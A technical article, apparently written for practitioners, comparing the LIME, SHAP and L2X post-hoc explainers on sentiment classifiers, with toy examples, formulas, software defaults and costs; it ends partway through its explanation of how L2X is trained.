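# Comparing LIME, SHAP and L2X on sentiment classifiers: where their token selections agree and diverge

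## Sentiment classifiers, token explanations and what counts as correct

A sentiment classifier estimates whether the writer of a text, usually a review, had a good or bad opinion of its subject. The estimate is normally a probability. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), for example, uses public classifiers for sentences from film reviews and takes only the probability of "positive" from each. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, 2016), SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations, 2017) and L2X (Learning to Explain, 2018) are methods for explaining such a prediction by identifying the words in the review that mattered to it, but they often select different words from the same review.

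LIME, SHAP and L2X are post-hoc explainers, which means they explain the predictions of a finished model without changing it. The alternative is to build the explanation into the model. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) designed a network whose first half picks a few words out of a review and whose second half predicts the rating from those words only. Post-hoc explainers need no such redesign. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, see this as the attraction of these explainers, because a developer can keep an accurate but opaque model and still get some account of what it does.

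### One review, one score

*Can I Trust the Explainer?* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2019) describes a made-up model simple enough to follow by hand. It scores film reviews from 0 (most negative) to 1 (most positive) by applying three rules in order. A review that contains "very good" gets 0.9. Otherwise, a review that contains "nice" gets 0.7, and if it contains neither, a review with "good" gets 0.6. All other reviews get 0. The review "The movie was good, it was actually nice" therefore scores 0.7, and it is clear from the rules that "nice" is responsible.

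Nobody can read the rules off a neural network in this way, so explainers rely on masking. Masking a token means deleting it or replacing it with something neutral, then seeing how the prediction changes. A token is one unit of the model's input, which can be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. On one beer review in the study by Camburu and colleagues, LIME and SHAP both ranked a comma among the top five tokens.

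In the toy model, masking "nice" lowers the score only from 0.7 to 0.6, because the rule for "good" then applies. Masking "good" alone changes nothing, but masking both words lowers the score to 0. An explainer that masked one word at a time would assign 0.1 to "nice" and 0 to "good", leaving 0.6 of the score unexplained. LIME and SHAP avoid this by masking many combinations of words.

How to mask a token is also a choice. LIME usually deletes words. In *Learning to Explain*, the paper that introduced L2X, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) set the numbers that represent a word inside the network to zero. Both methods leave gaps in the review, unlike the text most classifiers are trained on, so some of the change in score may come from the gaps rather than from the missing word.

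### A weight for every token, or a set of tokens

LIME and SHAP return an additive explanation: one signed weight per token, with the weights adding up to the prediction minus a baseline. If f(x) is the prediction for review x, b the baseline (what the model predicts when the words are missing) and w₁ to wₙ the weights of the n tokens, then

w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ ≈ f(x) − b.

Exact SHAP values and a baseline add up to the classifier's score for the text. LIME fits a simple model to the results of masking, so its weights add up to that score only approximately. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of additive explanation methods, puts LIME and KernelSHAP, a widely used way of estimating SHAP values, in one mathematical class. A weight's sign shows whether the token raises or lowers the score. In a favourable review with one complaint, "boring" would typically get a negative weight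 and "excellent" a positive one.

L2X returns a set S of k tokens, without signs. Ideally, this set is sufficient, meaning that it alone gives (almost) the same prediction as the whole review, f(S) ≈ f(x). A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller part of it is also sufficient. Lei and colleagues had the same ideal for the selections built into their network, which were meant to be short but still enough to predict from. For example, if their network gives a beer five stars for its looks, it should be able to select the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

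The two kinds of output can differ even when both are right, as a second review for the toy model shows.

| Review | Score | Additive weights | Minimal sufficient subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The movie was good, it was actually nice." | 0.7 | nice 0.4, good 0.3, all others 0 | nice |
| "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good." | 0.9 | good 0.417, nice 0.367, very 0.116, all others 0 | very, good |

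The two largest weights in the second review belong to "good" and "nice", but a text with only those two words scores 0.7, well short of 0.9. "Nice" gets its weight from masked versions of the review in which "very good" is no longer intact and "nice" determines the score, but it does not affect the score of the full review. Camburu and colleagues explain that additive weights describe the model's average behaviour in a neighbourhood of the review, while a sufficient subset applies to that review alone. They doubt that a direct comparison of L2X with LIME and SHAP is coherent, but they make one because other researchers already compare the two kinds of explainer and because LIME and SHAP are so popular.

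Sufficiency also depends on what "almost" means. If a difference of 0.1 is acceptable, "good" alone is sufficient for the first review. If only the label matters, and any score above 0.5 counts as positive, "good" alone or "nice" alone is sufficient for either review. A review can therefore have several sufficient subsets, and an explainer returning one of them does not show that the model ignores the rest.

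L2X selects a fixed number of words, k, rather than looking for the smallest subset. The user sets k beforehand, and it stays the same for every review; Chen and colleagues used ten words on film reviews. With k set to 2, L2X would have to select a second word besides "nice" in the first toy review, whether or not it was needed. L2X scores each token to choose the top k, so its output can serve as a ranking, but the scores do not add up to the prediction. Selecting a few words also assumes that the model bases its predictions on only a few, which is not true of every model. Camburu and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for some tasks, including sentiment analysis, but doubtful in general.

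### Faithful or merely plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities of explanations that researchers often confuse. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction.

Suppose a model that predicts reviewers' ratings of a beer's palate, roughly how it feels in the mouth, has learned to rely on the word "lacing". Lacing is the foam that clings to the glass as the beer goes down, so the word describes how the beer looks. An explainer that highlighted "lacing" would be entirely faithful to the model, though a reader might well mistake the model's odd reliance on the word for a failure of the explainer.

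Camburu and colleagues found explanations that looked plausible but were wrong in a real network. The network was of a type designed by Lei and colleagues, which makes it possible to establish that certain words had no influence. For one beer review, the only relevant word for the palate model was "gorgeous", while "mouthfeel" and "lacing" contributed nothing. LIME and SHAP both ranked those two words highest, and L2X placed them in its top four. A human judge who assumed that the model behaved sensibly could easily have marked these selections as correct, at least for "mouthfeel", which is nearly a synonym for palate.

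In the beer reviews, the ratings for different aspects have an average correlation of 63.5%, so praise for a beer's looks helps predict what the reviewer thought of the rest. This makes it understandable that a model would use "gorgeous" to predict the palate rating. Other datasets contain cruder shortcuts. Camburu and colleagues cite work on a dataset of sentence pairs, where a model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Networks trained on this dataset may rely heavily on single words, such as "sleeping" as a sign of contradiction.

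Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in tests of faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation is faithful would not need the explanation. They also object to comparing explanations with words that annotators have marked as important, since annotators mark what a model *should* use. They consider even a measurable benefit to users weak evidence of faithfulness. They imagine an explainer that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Its users would quickly get better at spotting the model's mistakes but would learn nothing about how it works.

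The remaining option is to test an explanation against the model, but every explanation simplifies, so any method will misrepresent the model on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no strictly faithful method will be found, and propose measuring how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. Word weights also assume that each part of the text contributes independently. The toy model violates this assumption because "very" adds nothing alone and 0.3 next to "good". An additive explanation has to represent both effects with a single number, 0.116.

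### The reviews

Four collections of English-language reviews supply most of the evidence on the three explainers.

- IMDb, officially Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, has 25,000 strongly positive or negative film reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, with an average length of 231 words.
- SST, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank by Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, consists of 11,855 single sentences from film reviews, with separate sentiment labels for the phrases inside them. Sentences in the two-class version, SST-2, average about 18 words according to the survey *Deep Learning-based Sentiment Classification* (2023).
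- Yelp Polarity, which goes back to *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2015), contains 560,000 training and 38,000 test reviews of restaurants and other businesses, each either positive or negative and about 153 words long on average.
- BeerAdvocate, from *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews* (2012), comprises about 1.6 million beer reviews averaging 145 words, with separate star ratings for appearance, aroma, palate and taste. Annotators have marked which sentences discuss which aspect in 994 of them.

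Models for BeerAdvocate usually predict a rating between 0 and 1, not a probability of "positive". The explainers work the same way on either number.

The length of a text strongly affects how informative a list of its top words is. Ten tokens are more than half of a typical SST-2 sentence and about 4% of a typical IMDb review. Two lists of ten drawn at random would share five or six tokens on SST-2 and usually none on IMDb.

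### The classifiers, then and now

The models have changed more than the datasets. *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (Gosai, De and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy on the standard benchmarks of about 82% for early word-counting methods, 90–93% for recurrent networks (which process a text word by word), 94–97% for transformers such as BERT, and 97–98% for large language models. Transformers compute each token's representation from all the other tokens in the text. Developers fine-tune a transformer already trained on a large body of general text by training it further on labelled reviews.

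These smaller models are still used alongside large language models, as are much simpler ones. On a sample of IMDb reviews, *Poodle* (2025) reports 93.7% accuracy for a large language model and competitive accuracy for a fine-tuned BERT. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), most large language models matched or beat a fine-tuned BERT-like model on sentiment when given only an instruction. Shanto, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *From TF-IDF to Transformers*, compared seven classifiers on IMDb. RoBERTa, a refinement of BERT, scored highest at 93.0%, and a linear model based on word frequencies reached 89.6%. They limited their transformers' input to 128 tokens, well below the length of an average IMDb review. A word beyond such a cut-off cannot have influenced the prediction, even if it clearly expresses sentiment.

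SHAP is also used on these newer models. Shanto and colleagues use it to explain their transformers. Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, applied it to DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, on SST-2 and found the results noisy and sensitive to the set-up. *DMDIntel* (2026) includes SHAP rankings for two language models of three to four billion parameters, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. On negative sentences, SHAP tended to rank words like "conference" and "scheduled" above "unable" and "shrieking". This is a fault in SHAP only if the models relied on the more emotional words. Zia and Malik call SHAP and LIME the two most widely adopted post-hoc methods, and run both on classifiers of hateful and offensive language in Urdu, Arabic, Hebrew and Persian.

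L2X appears in none of these 2026 comparisons, and the evidence on it comes mostly from older and smaller networks. In 2018, Chen and colleagues tested it on a convolutional network, whose filters respond to three neighbouring words at a time, and on a recurrent network. Both classified about 90% of IMDb reviews correctly. Camburu and colleagues used recurrent convolutional networks in 2019. *SIMPLE* (2022), which addressed the L2X problem of choosing k words on BeerAdvocate, used a network of four convolutional layers and one dense layer. Masking one word in a convolutional network disturbs only a few neighbouring filter responses, but in a transformer it can alter the representation of every other token. Comparisons of the three explainers on the older networks are therefore weak evidence of how they would compare on BERT or a large language model.

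## Running LIME and SHAP on a review

LIME and SHAP can both use regression to explain a prediction. They make many copies of one review, mask different words in each, and score every copy with the classifier. They then fit a linear model that predicts the score from the words left in a copy, and use its coefficients as the token weights.

LIME and SHAP differ in what their coefficients are meant to represent. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) classify 26 explainers by how they remove parts of the input, which behaviour of the model they analyse and how they summarise each part's influence. LIME and SHAP both analyse the prediction itself. LIME summarises each part's influence with the linear model that fits best near the review, while SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

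In the formulas below, M is the number of words in the review. A list z of M ones and zeros describes a masked copy of the review, with a one for each word kept, and f(z) is the classifier's score for that copy.

### LIME step by step

1. LIME makes N copies of the review. For each copy it draws a number from 1 to M, all equally likely, and deletes that many words at random.
2. The classifier scores every copy.
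3. LIME gives each copy a weight, which is higher the closer the copy is to the full review.
4. It fits a linear model to the weighted scores, using no more than K words.
5. The user sees those K words and their coefficients, starting with the largest in absolute size.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, write the fitting as a single objective. LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises

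Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g),

where the sum runs over all copies, π(z) is the weight of a copy and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. For text, the penalty is zero if g uses at most K words and infinite if it uses more. Finding the best K words exactly would take too long. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore choose them with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to zero, and then fit the coefficients of the chosen words by least squares.

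The weight of a copy is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the full review and σ, the kernel width, controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. For text, D is the cosine distance, which is 1 − √t for a copy that keeps a fraction t of its words. With the default width in the LIME software, the weight is 0.98 for a copy missing a tenth of its words, 0.50 for one missing half, and 0.02 for one missing nine tenths.

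*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) notes that the weight of each copy depends only on the number of deleted words, so a rave review without "superb" counts as just as close to the original as the same review without "the". The neighbourhood is also large for a local method, because about half of the copies lack more than half of their words, and these copies still carry roughly a sixth of the total weight.

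Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on reviews of books and DVDs, with 15,000 copies per review and K set to 10. They trained two kinds of interpretable classifier, sparse logistic regression and decision trees, to use at most ten words for any one review. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. A simpler procedure that removed words one at a time did much worse on the trees, where removing a single word often doesn't change the prediction.

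### How the software differs from the paper

Most users run LIME through its Python package, which departs from the paper in several ways.

| | Paper | Python package |
|---|---|---|
| Copies per review | 15,000 in the tests on reviews | 5,000 |
| Words reported | 10 in the tests on reviews | 10 |
| Weight of a copy | exp(−D²/σ²), with σ tuned on data | exp(−D²/2ν²), with ν = 0.25 |
| How it chooses the words | lasso | one at a time for up to six words, otherwise by largest weight |
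| Final fit | least squares | ridge regression |

The kernel width is 25 in the package because the code multiplies distances by 100. Without that scaling, the width would be 0.25, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.35 in the paper because of the extra 2 in the formula. Ridge regression penalizes large coefficients, but with 5,000 copies and a few dozen distinct words, the penalty is so small that Mardaoui and Garreau ignore it.

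LIME's method of choosing words depends on how many are requested, which matters for comparisons. According to its documentation, the package adds words to the model one at a time when asked for six or fewer. For a longer list, it fits a model with all the words and keeps those with the largest weights. The five words from a run with K = 5 can therefore differ from the first five of a run with K = 10, even when both runs use the same perturbed copies of the review.

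By default, the package also treats all occurrences of a word as one feature. If "good" appears three times, LIME deletes all three together and reports one weight for them. The documentation advises switching this off only for classifiers that use word order, which include convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers. Each occurrence then gets its own weight, and the package replaces words with a made-up placeholder instead of deleting them. DIANNA's *lime_text*, a wrapper around LIME, treats occurrences separately by default, so two people who ran LIME with default settings may have masked the same review differently.

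By default, LIME splits a text at punctuation as well as spaces, so "doesn't" becomes "doesn" and "t", and a comma cannot receive a weight. The comma that LIME ranked highly for Camburu and colleagues must have come from a different splitting rule.

### What LIME's weights converge to

LIME deletes words at random, so its weights vary somewhat between runs. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that they settle on fixed values as the number of copies grows, and derived a formula for those values. In the simplest case, with a kernel so wide that all copies count equally, the weight of word j is approximately proportional to

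(average score of copies containing word j) − (average of the same quantity over the other words).

LIME gives a word a large weight if the copies that contain it score higher than copies containing other words typically do, which is a reasonable measure of importance. The full formula also shows that if a classifier is the sum of two simpler ones, its LIME weights are the sum of theirs, apart from sampling noise. The weights for a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, are therefore the average of its trees' weights.

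Mardaoui and Garreau worked out LIME's weights in detail for two kinds of classifier, one of which is a linear model based on TF-IDF. TF-IDF counts words, gives more importance to those that are rare in the collection, and rescales the counts for each text. For this model, LIME's weight for a word is about 1.36 times the product of the model's coefficient for the word and the word's TF-IDF value. The factor is above 1 because, after LIME deletes words, the rescaling increases the values of those that remain.

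The other kind is a decision tree that checks whether certain words are present. If the tree checks for a single word, LIME gives that word a weight of 1 and all others 0. A slightly more complex tree from the paper returns 1 if a review contains "food" or both "about" and "everything", and 0 otherwise. LIME gives all three words clearly positive weights, with the largest for "food", and gives the other words weights near 0. In 100 runs on a Yelp review with 35 distinct words, the actual weights matched the predicted ones.

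These guarantees don't cover the step that limits the list to K words, and there is no comparable result for neural networks. The number of copies the proof requires also grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and with exp(10/ν²). At the default width, the second factor alone is about 10⁶⁹. The good match in the experiments suggests that far fewer copies are enough in practice, at least for simple models and short reviews.

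The kernel width in LIME can change the sign of a word's weight. In one example, the word "came" counted against the prediction at a width of about 0.1 and for it above 0.2. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width, and they consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

### Shapley values

The "food" rule also shows that LIME's weights need not add up to the change in the score. With a long review and a very wide kernel, Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas give about 0.7 to "food" and 0.2 each to "about" and "everything". These weights total about 1.1, although the score can only rise from 0 to 1. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the score for the full review and the baseline score.

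To calculate them, imagine starting with a fully masked review and revealing its words one by one in random order. The classifier scores the text after each step. A word's Shapley value is the average change in score at the moment it appears, taken over all possible orders. As a formula, the value φᵢ of word i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of words other than word i, and |S| is the number of words in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S appear before word i.

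Only three words matter to the "food" rule, and they can appear in six orders. "Food" raises the score from 0 to 1 in four of them, and fails to do so only when "about" and "everything" have both appeared already. Its value is therefore 4/6, or 0.67, and each of the other two words gets 1/6. (The weights of 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good" in the toy film review come from the same kind of averaging.)

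Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, showed that Shapley values are the only additive explanation with three properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the weights and the baseline add up exactly to the prediction.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the input gets a weight of zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a word adds at least as much as before to every possible set of other words, the word's weight does not fall.

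Missingness has little effect on text, where an explainer only weights tokens that are in the review. Local accuracy rules out weights like the 1.1 above. Consistency is perhaps the most attractive of the three, since it would be odd for a word's weight to fall when the model relies on it more.

The proof assumes that f(S), the score of a review with only some of its words, is already known. But a classifier needs a complete input, so someone has to decide how to fill the gaps. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* distinguishes three common methods. The first uses a single fixed replacement. The second averages the score over replacements taken from other texts, whether or not they fit the remaining words. The third averages only over replacements that are likely given the remaining words. The two kinds of averaging agree only if features are statistically independent, and the words of a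 sentence are not. Two people who choose different methods can therefore both calculate exact Shapley values for the same prediction and get different numbers.

### KernelSHAP: the same regression with different weights

An exact calculation needs the score of every possible copy, and a review of M words has 2^M of them. KernelSHAP instead estimates the values by regression on a sample of copies, much as LIME does. The main change is the weight of each copy. If s is the number of words a copy keeps, the weight is

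(M − 1) / (C(M,s) · s · (M − s)),

where C(M,s) is the number of different ways to keep s words out of M.

LIME gives the most weight to nearly complete copies, whereas this formula gives the most weight to copies that are either nearly complete or nearly empty. In a review of 200 words, the copies with a single word have a combined weight of 1, and so do the copies with a single word missing. The copies with exactly half of the words are far more numerous, but their combined weight is only 0.02. For the full review and the empty one, the formula divides by zero, so their weight is treated as infinite. KernelSHAP therefore requires the linear model to match the classifier's scores for these two exactly, which guarantees local accuracy.

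The formula produces Shapley values because it corrects for how regression uses the copies. To estimate the effect of one word, a regression compares copies with and without it. At a given size s, these comparisons count in proportion to s · (M − s), so copies with half of their words have the most influence. In the Shapley formula, a word is equally likely to appear first, last or anywhere in between, so every size should count the same. Dividing by s · (M − s) cancels the extra influence of copies with about half of their words, and dividing by C(M,s) prevents sizes with more possible copies from dominating.

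LIME samples masked copies of every size equally often, which gives copies that keep about half the words the most influence, and its kernel then shifts the emphasis towards fuller copies. If the score depends on only a few words of a long review, LIME and SHAP both average the change in score when a word is added to a partly masked review. Shapley values give equal importance to every fraction t of words kept, while LIME gives each fraction an importance proportional to t · (1 − t) · π(t), where π(t) is the kernel weight of a copy that keeps that fraction.

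Giving fuller copies more weight, as the default kernel does, reduces LIME's weight for "food" from 0.70 to about 0.57, because fuller copies more often contain both "about" and "everything", and in those copies "food" makes no difference. Neither 0.57 nor the Shapley value of 0.67 is a mistake, because they measure slightly different things about the same rule.

According to the SHAP documentation, since version 0.47.0 KernelSHAP by default selects ten features and gives weights only to those. Earlier versions used a statistical criterion to decide how many features to keep when they had sampled only a small part of the possible copies. The weights still have to add up to the prediction minus the baseline, so in a 200-word review ten tokens share credit that exact Shapley values could spread over all 200. Comparing longer lists or complete rankings requires switching this setting off.

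### Four procedures called SHAP

When a paper reports "SHAP values" for a sentiment classifier, they may come from the partition explainer rather than KernelSHAP. In *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, an example in the SHAP documentation, the general SHAP explainer automatically chooses the partition explainer for a DistilBERT classifier. ferret, a library that runs several explainers on text classifiers, also uses the partition explainer under the name SHAP.

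The partition explainer arranges the tokens in a tree. Neighbouring tokens form small groups, which merge into larger ones until a single group covers the whole review. Working down from the top, the explainer gets the model's scores with each half of a group masked, then divides the group's credit between the halves, treating them as a team of two. It does this once with the rest of the review masked and once with it present. Further down the tree, it uses various combinations of masked and present text. The results are Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for teams whose members belong to groups. According to SHAP, Owen and Shapley values are identical for a linear model.

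For other models the grouping can matter a lot, as the "food" rule shows. The LIME figures in this table are for a long review and an unlimited number of copies.

| Procedure | food | about | everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, very wide kernel | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| LIME, default kernel | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Exact Shapley values (which KernelSHAP estimates) | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Partition explainer, "about" grouped with "everything" | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
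| Partition explainer, "food" grouped with "about" | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

In the last row, "everything" gets no credit, although it has the same role in the rule as "about". This is because "food" and "about" always appear together there. If they are added before "everything", "food" has already raised the score, and if "everything" is added first, it can't raise the score on its own. On this rule, the two versions of the partition explainer differ more from each other than LIME does from exact Shapley values.

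Deep-SHAP and Grad-SHAP use the network's internals instead of masking words, so they cannot explain a classifier that only returns scores. Deep-SHAP builds on an earlier method, DeepLIFT. It compares each unit's activity on the review with its activity on a baseline input, then passes the differences back layer by layer to the input. Grad-SHAP takes points between a baseline and the review and measures how sensitive the score is to small changes at each point. It then multiplies the average sensitivity by the difference between the review and the baseline.

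Words can't be changed by small amounts, so both methods work on the numerical vectors that represent words inside the network. They assign a value to each entry of a vector, and the user adds up each token's values to get its weight. The baseline is also a set of vectors, such as all zeros or the vectors of other reviews, and need not correspond to readable text. Both methods approximate Shapley values under simplifying assumptions about the network that a real sentiment classifier may not meet.

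### Choosing what goes in the gaps

For text, SHAP's partition explainer replaces hidden tokens with the tokenizer's mask token if there is one, and otherwise with an ellipsis. BERT and related models have a mask token, which they learned to fill in before being trained to classify sentiment. SHAP's documentation also describes an option to replace consecutive hidden tokens with a single mask.

The choice of replacement can greatly change an explanation. In the DistilBERT example, the sentence "I like this movie." has a logit (log-odds) score of 5.16 in favour of "positive", a probability of about 99%. Replacing "like" and "this" with a mask token each lowers the score by 4.56, to 0.60 (65%), while replacing both with a single ellipsis lowers it by only 0.94, to 4.22 (still about 99%).

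The mask token keeps every other word in its place, and it has at least appeared in the model's pre-training. Reviewers use ellipses themselves, but the classifier may still classify a sentence like "I ... movie." as positive. Deleting words, as LIME does by default, adds no foreign symbols but moves the remaining words together. Removing "not" from "not good" leaves a fluent phrase with the opposite meaning, which is a useful test of how the model treats "not".

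The replacement also determines the baseline, which is the score of a completely masked copy of the review. In the DistilBERT example, the baselines for the two IMDb reviews are probabilities of 0.437 and 0.461, which differ even though both inputs contain only masks. Both are close to neutral, so the weights are easy to read as reasons for or against a positive verdict. This near-neutrality comes from the classifier, and SHAP does not guarantee it.

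With KernelSHAP, the user can instead supply background data, a set of inputs from which the software draws values to fill the gaps. The weights then explain why a review differs from typical ones. Background data suits tables of numbers, where one patient's age can stand in for another's. It is harder to justify replacing the seventeenth word of one review with the seventeenth word of another, so a single neutral replacement is more natural for text.

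### Probability or logit

LIME's documentation specifies a function that returns probabilities. SHAP can explain either probabilities or logits, and its DistilBERT example includes both for the same reviews.

One of these is a mostly favourable review of an action film, with reservations, and the classifier gives it a 98% probability of being positive. On the probability scale, "Worth" has the largest weight at +0.164, followed by "interesting" at +0.115, "but" at −0.114 and "nothing" at −0.111. On the logit scale, "but" comes first at −1.74 and "nothing" second at −1.31, ahead of "Worth" at +1.25. A reader would conclude from the first list that the praise influenced the classifier most, and from the second that the reservations did.

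Logits give a fuller account of the evidence on both sides when the classifier is confident, because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1. Once a review is at 98%, removing a negative word can raise the probability by at most two percentage points, while the logit can still rise a lot. This is a better reason for using logits than the one stated in the example, which is that probabilities are not additive. That cannot be the whole argument, because SHAP's weights add up exactly on either scale. Probabilities are better for someone who wants to know what could have changed the published score. They are also easier to read, since a weight of 0.164 is 16.4 percentage points.

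A fair comparison of LIME and SHAP has to use the same scale for both. Otherwise, some of their disagreement will come from the difference in scale rather than from the explainers.

The other IMDb review in the example complains of cheap sets, stilted dialogue and one-dimensional characters, yet the classifier gives it a 92% probability of being positive. SHAP attributes more than half of the rise above the baseline to the word "good" in a passage about people who think the series *Babylon 5* is good science fiction. The classifier seems to have treated an opinion that the reviewer rejects as the reviewer's own. With its default settings, LIME could not have singled out this "good", because the word also appears earlier in the review and LIME would have given both occurrences a single weight.

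### The cost of an explanation

Most of the computation in LIME and SHAP comes from running the classifier on all the copies. The numbers below are for a review with 200 tokens.

| Procedure | Copies to score |
|---|---|
| LIME, default | 5,000 |
| KernelSHAP, default, one replacement | 2,448 |
| KernelSHAP, default, 100 background texts | 244,800 |
| Partition explainer, default | 500 |
| Partition explainer, complete | about 40,000 |
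| Exact Shapley values | about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |

KernelSHAP's default is 2M + 2,048 samples. With background data, it scores each sample once for every background text and averages the results, so the computation grows in proportion to the size of the background. According to SHAP's *Exact explainer*, the computation needed for exact Shapley values doubles with each additional token, while for exact Owen values on a balanced tree it grows with the square of the length. The partition explainer's default of 500 comes from an older copy of *_partition.py*, the SHAP file that implements it.

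Five hundred copies are not enough to separate 200 tokens. Spread evenly, they would divide the review into little more than sixteen groups of about a dozen tokens each. The partition explainer uses them more efficiently by always splitting the group with the largest remaining effect first. When the copies run out, the tokens in an unsplit group share its credit equally. In the DistilBERT example, the eight tokens of "a 'sci-fi' setting." share a total of −0.013, which is too small to matter. But on the logit scale, the four tokens of "it is to good" share 1.45, the largest positive value in that review. Each gets about 0.36, so a list of the top tokens would include "is" and "to" because they are grouped with "good". Raising the number of copies solves this problem and is worth doing when comparing individual tokens.

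More copies also make LIME and KernelSHAP more stable from one run to the next. Longer reviews need more copies because the regression estimates one coefficient for each distinct word or token. By default, LIME fits its regression to 5,000 scores whether the text is a single SST-2 sentence or a long IMDb review, and KernelSHAP's default number of scores grows only slightly with length.

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain one prediction of a random forest in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. Neural networks generally take longer. In the DistilBERT example, SHAP's partition explainer needed about eight seconds per review on 20 IMDb reviews, even with each cut to 500 characters. Explaining all 25,000 IMDb test reviews with LIME's default of 5,000 copies per review would require running the classifier 125 million times, which helps explain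 why researchers often compare explainers on a sample of reviews.

### Newer versions of LIME and faster Shapley values

*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) lists nearly fifty variants of LIME and groups them by the problems they address, such as unstable weights, a poor fit to the classifier or slow computation. Only two are specifically for text. AttentionLIME uses a transformer's attention weights to decide which words are worth masking, so it needs fewer copies but requires access to the model. SS-LIME replaces words with others of similar meaning so that the copies remain coherent. This can make a word's influence harder to measure, because swapping "excellent" for "superb" may leave the score unchanged.

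Among the general-purpose variants of LIME, OptiLIME chooses the kernel width automatically, balancing stability against fit, and S-LIME estimates how many copies a stable explanation needs. Anchors, another variant, returns rules instead of word weights, for example that "not bad" indicates a positive review. Its output is closer to a sufficient subset than to an additive explanation.

These variants have mostly not replaced the original. Knab and colleagues found public code for only half of them, and many papers compare a new variant only with standard LIME, so it is hard to tell which variant is best. Results reported for "LIME" usually come from the 2016 method with the package's default settings.

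The usual way to save time when calculating Shapley values is to choose the copies more carefully. The R package kernelshap calculates exact values for inputs of up to eight features, which takes at most 256 combinations. For longer inputs, it combines some exact calculation with sampling in pairs, following a 2021 paper by Covert and Lee. In each pair, one copy keeps exactly the features that the other leaves out, so chance imbalances in one tend to cancel those in the other. If each word is a feature, eight features cover only a very short sentence, but a user could instead treat each sentence as a feature and get exact sentence-level values for reviews of up to eight sentences.

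Other tools adapt the calculation to newer classifiers. *BERT meets Shapley* (Kokalj et al., 2021) extends SHAP to transformers and demonstrates it on texts with positive, neutral and negative labels. shapiq's *Explaining Sentiment Analysis* treats each token of a review as a player in a game and calculates Shapley values for a DistilBERT model trained on IMDb. Such tools make SHAP more practical on transformers, but the user still has to choose a replacement for hidden tokens and a scale for the score.

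## Training L2X and reading its selections

LIME and SHAP compute each review's explanation from scratch, whereas L2X trains a neural network, the selector, on a whole collection of reviews. The trained selector can then pick out the k most important words of any review in a single step. In the classification by Covert and colleagues, LIME and SHAP measure how words change the prediction, while L2X measures how closely a few words can reproduce it.

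### The aim: k informative words

L2X looks for the k words that carry the most mutual information about the classifier's output. Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a classifier labels half of all reviews positive. Without seeing any words, a reader has one bit of uncertainty about the output. If the selected words always let the reader predict the output with 90% confidence, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the words carry 0.53 bits of mutual information.

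In symbols, with X_S for the selected words and Y for the classifier's output,

I(X_S; Y) = E[ log ( p(X_S, Y) / (p(X_S) · p(Y)) ) ],

where E is an average over the collection. The fraction compares how often a selection and an output occur together with how often they would do so by chance. If the words say nothing about the output, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

This is an average over many reviews, but Chen and colleagues prove that the best selector also makes the best choice for each review x. It picks the k words S that minimise

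E[ log 1/P(Y | x_S) ],

which is the average length of the message needed to tell someone the output once they have seen those words.

P(Y | x_S) is the classifier's typical output for reviews that contain the selected words, not its output for a text of those words alone. The best selection therefore depends on the other reviews in the collection. The toy model from earlier gives "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good" a score of 0.9 because of "very good". Suppose k is 1, so L2X can select only one word. If "very" appears only before "good" in the collection, it is an ideal choice because it identifies the score. If other reviews contain "very dull", "very" is a much worse choice, even though the model's rules are the same.

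### Making the aim trainable

A 400-word review has about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ possible selections of ten words, far too many to compare, so L2X uses two approximations.

The first is another network, the predictor, which estimates the classifier's output from the selected words. If Q is its estimate, then

E[ log P(Y | X_S) ] ≥ E[ log Q(Y | X_S) ],

with equality only if the estimate is exactly right. The left side is the mutual information minus a constant that does not depend on the selection. Raising the right side therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for the mutual information, known as a variational lower bound. One predictor handles every possible selection, because it always receives a full-length review in which the vectors of unselected words are zero.

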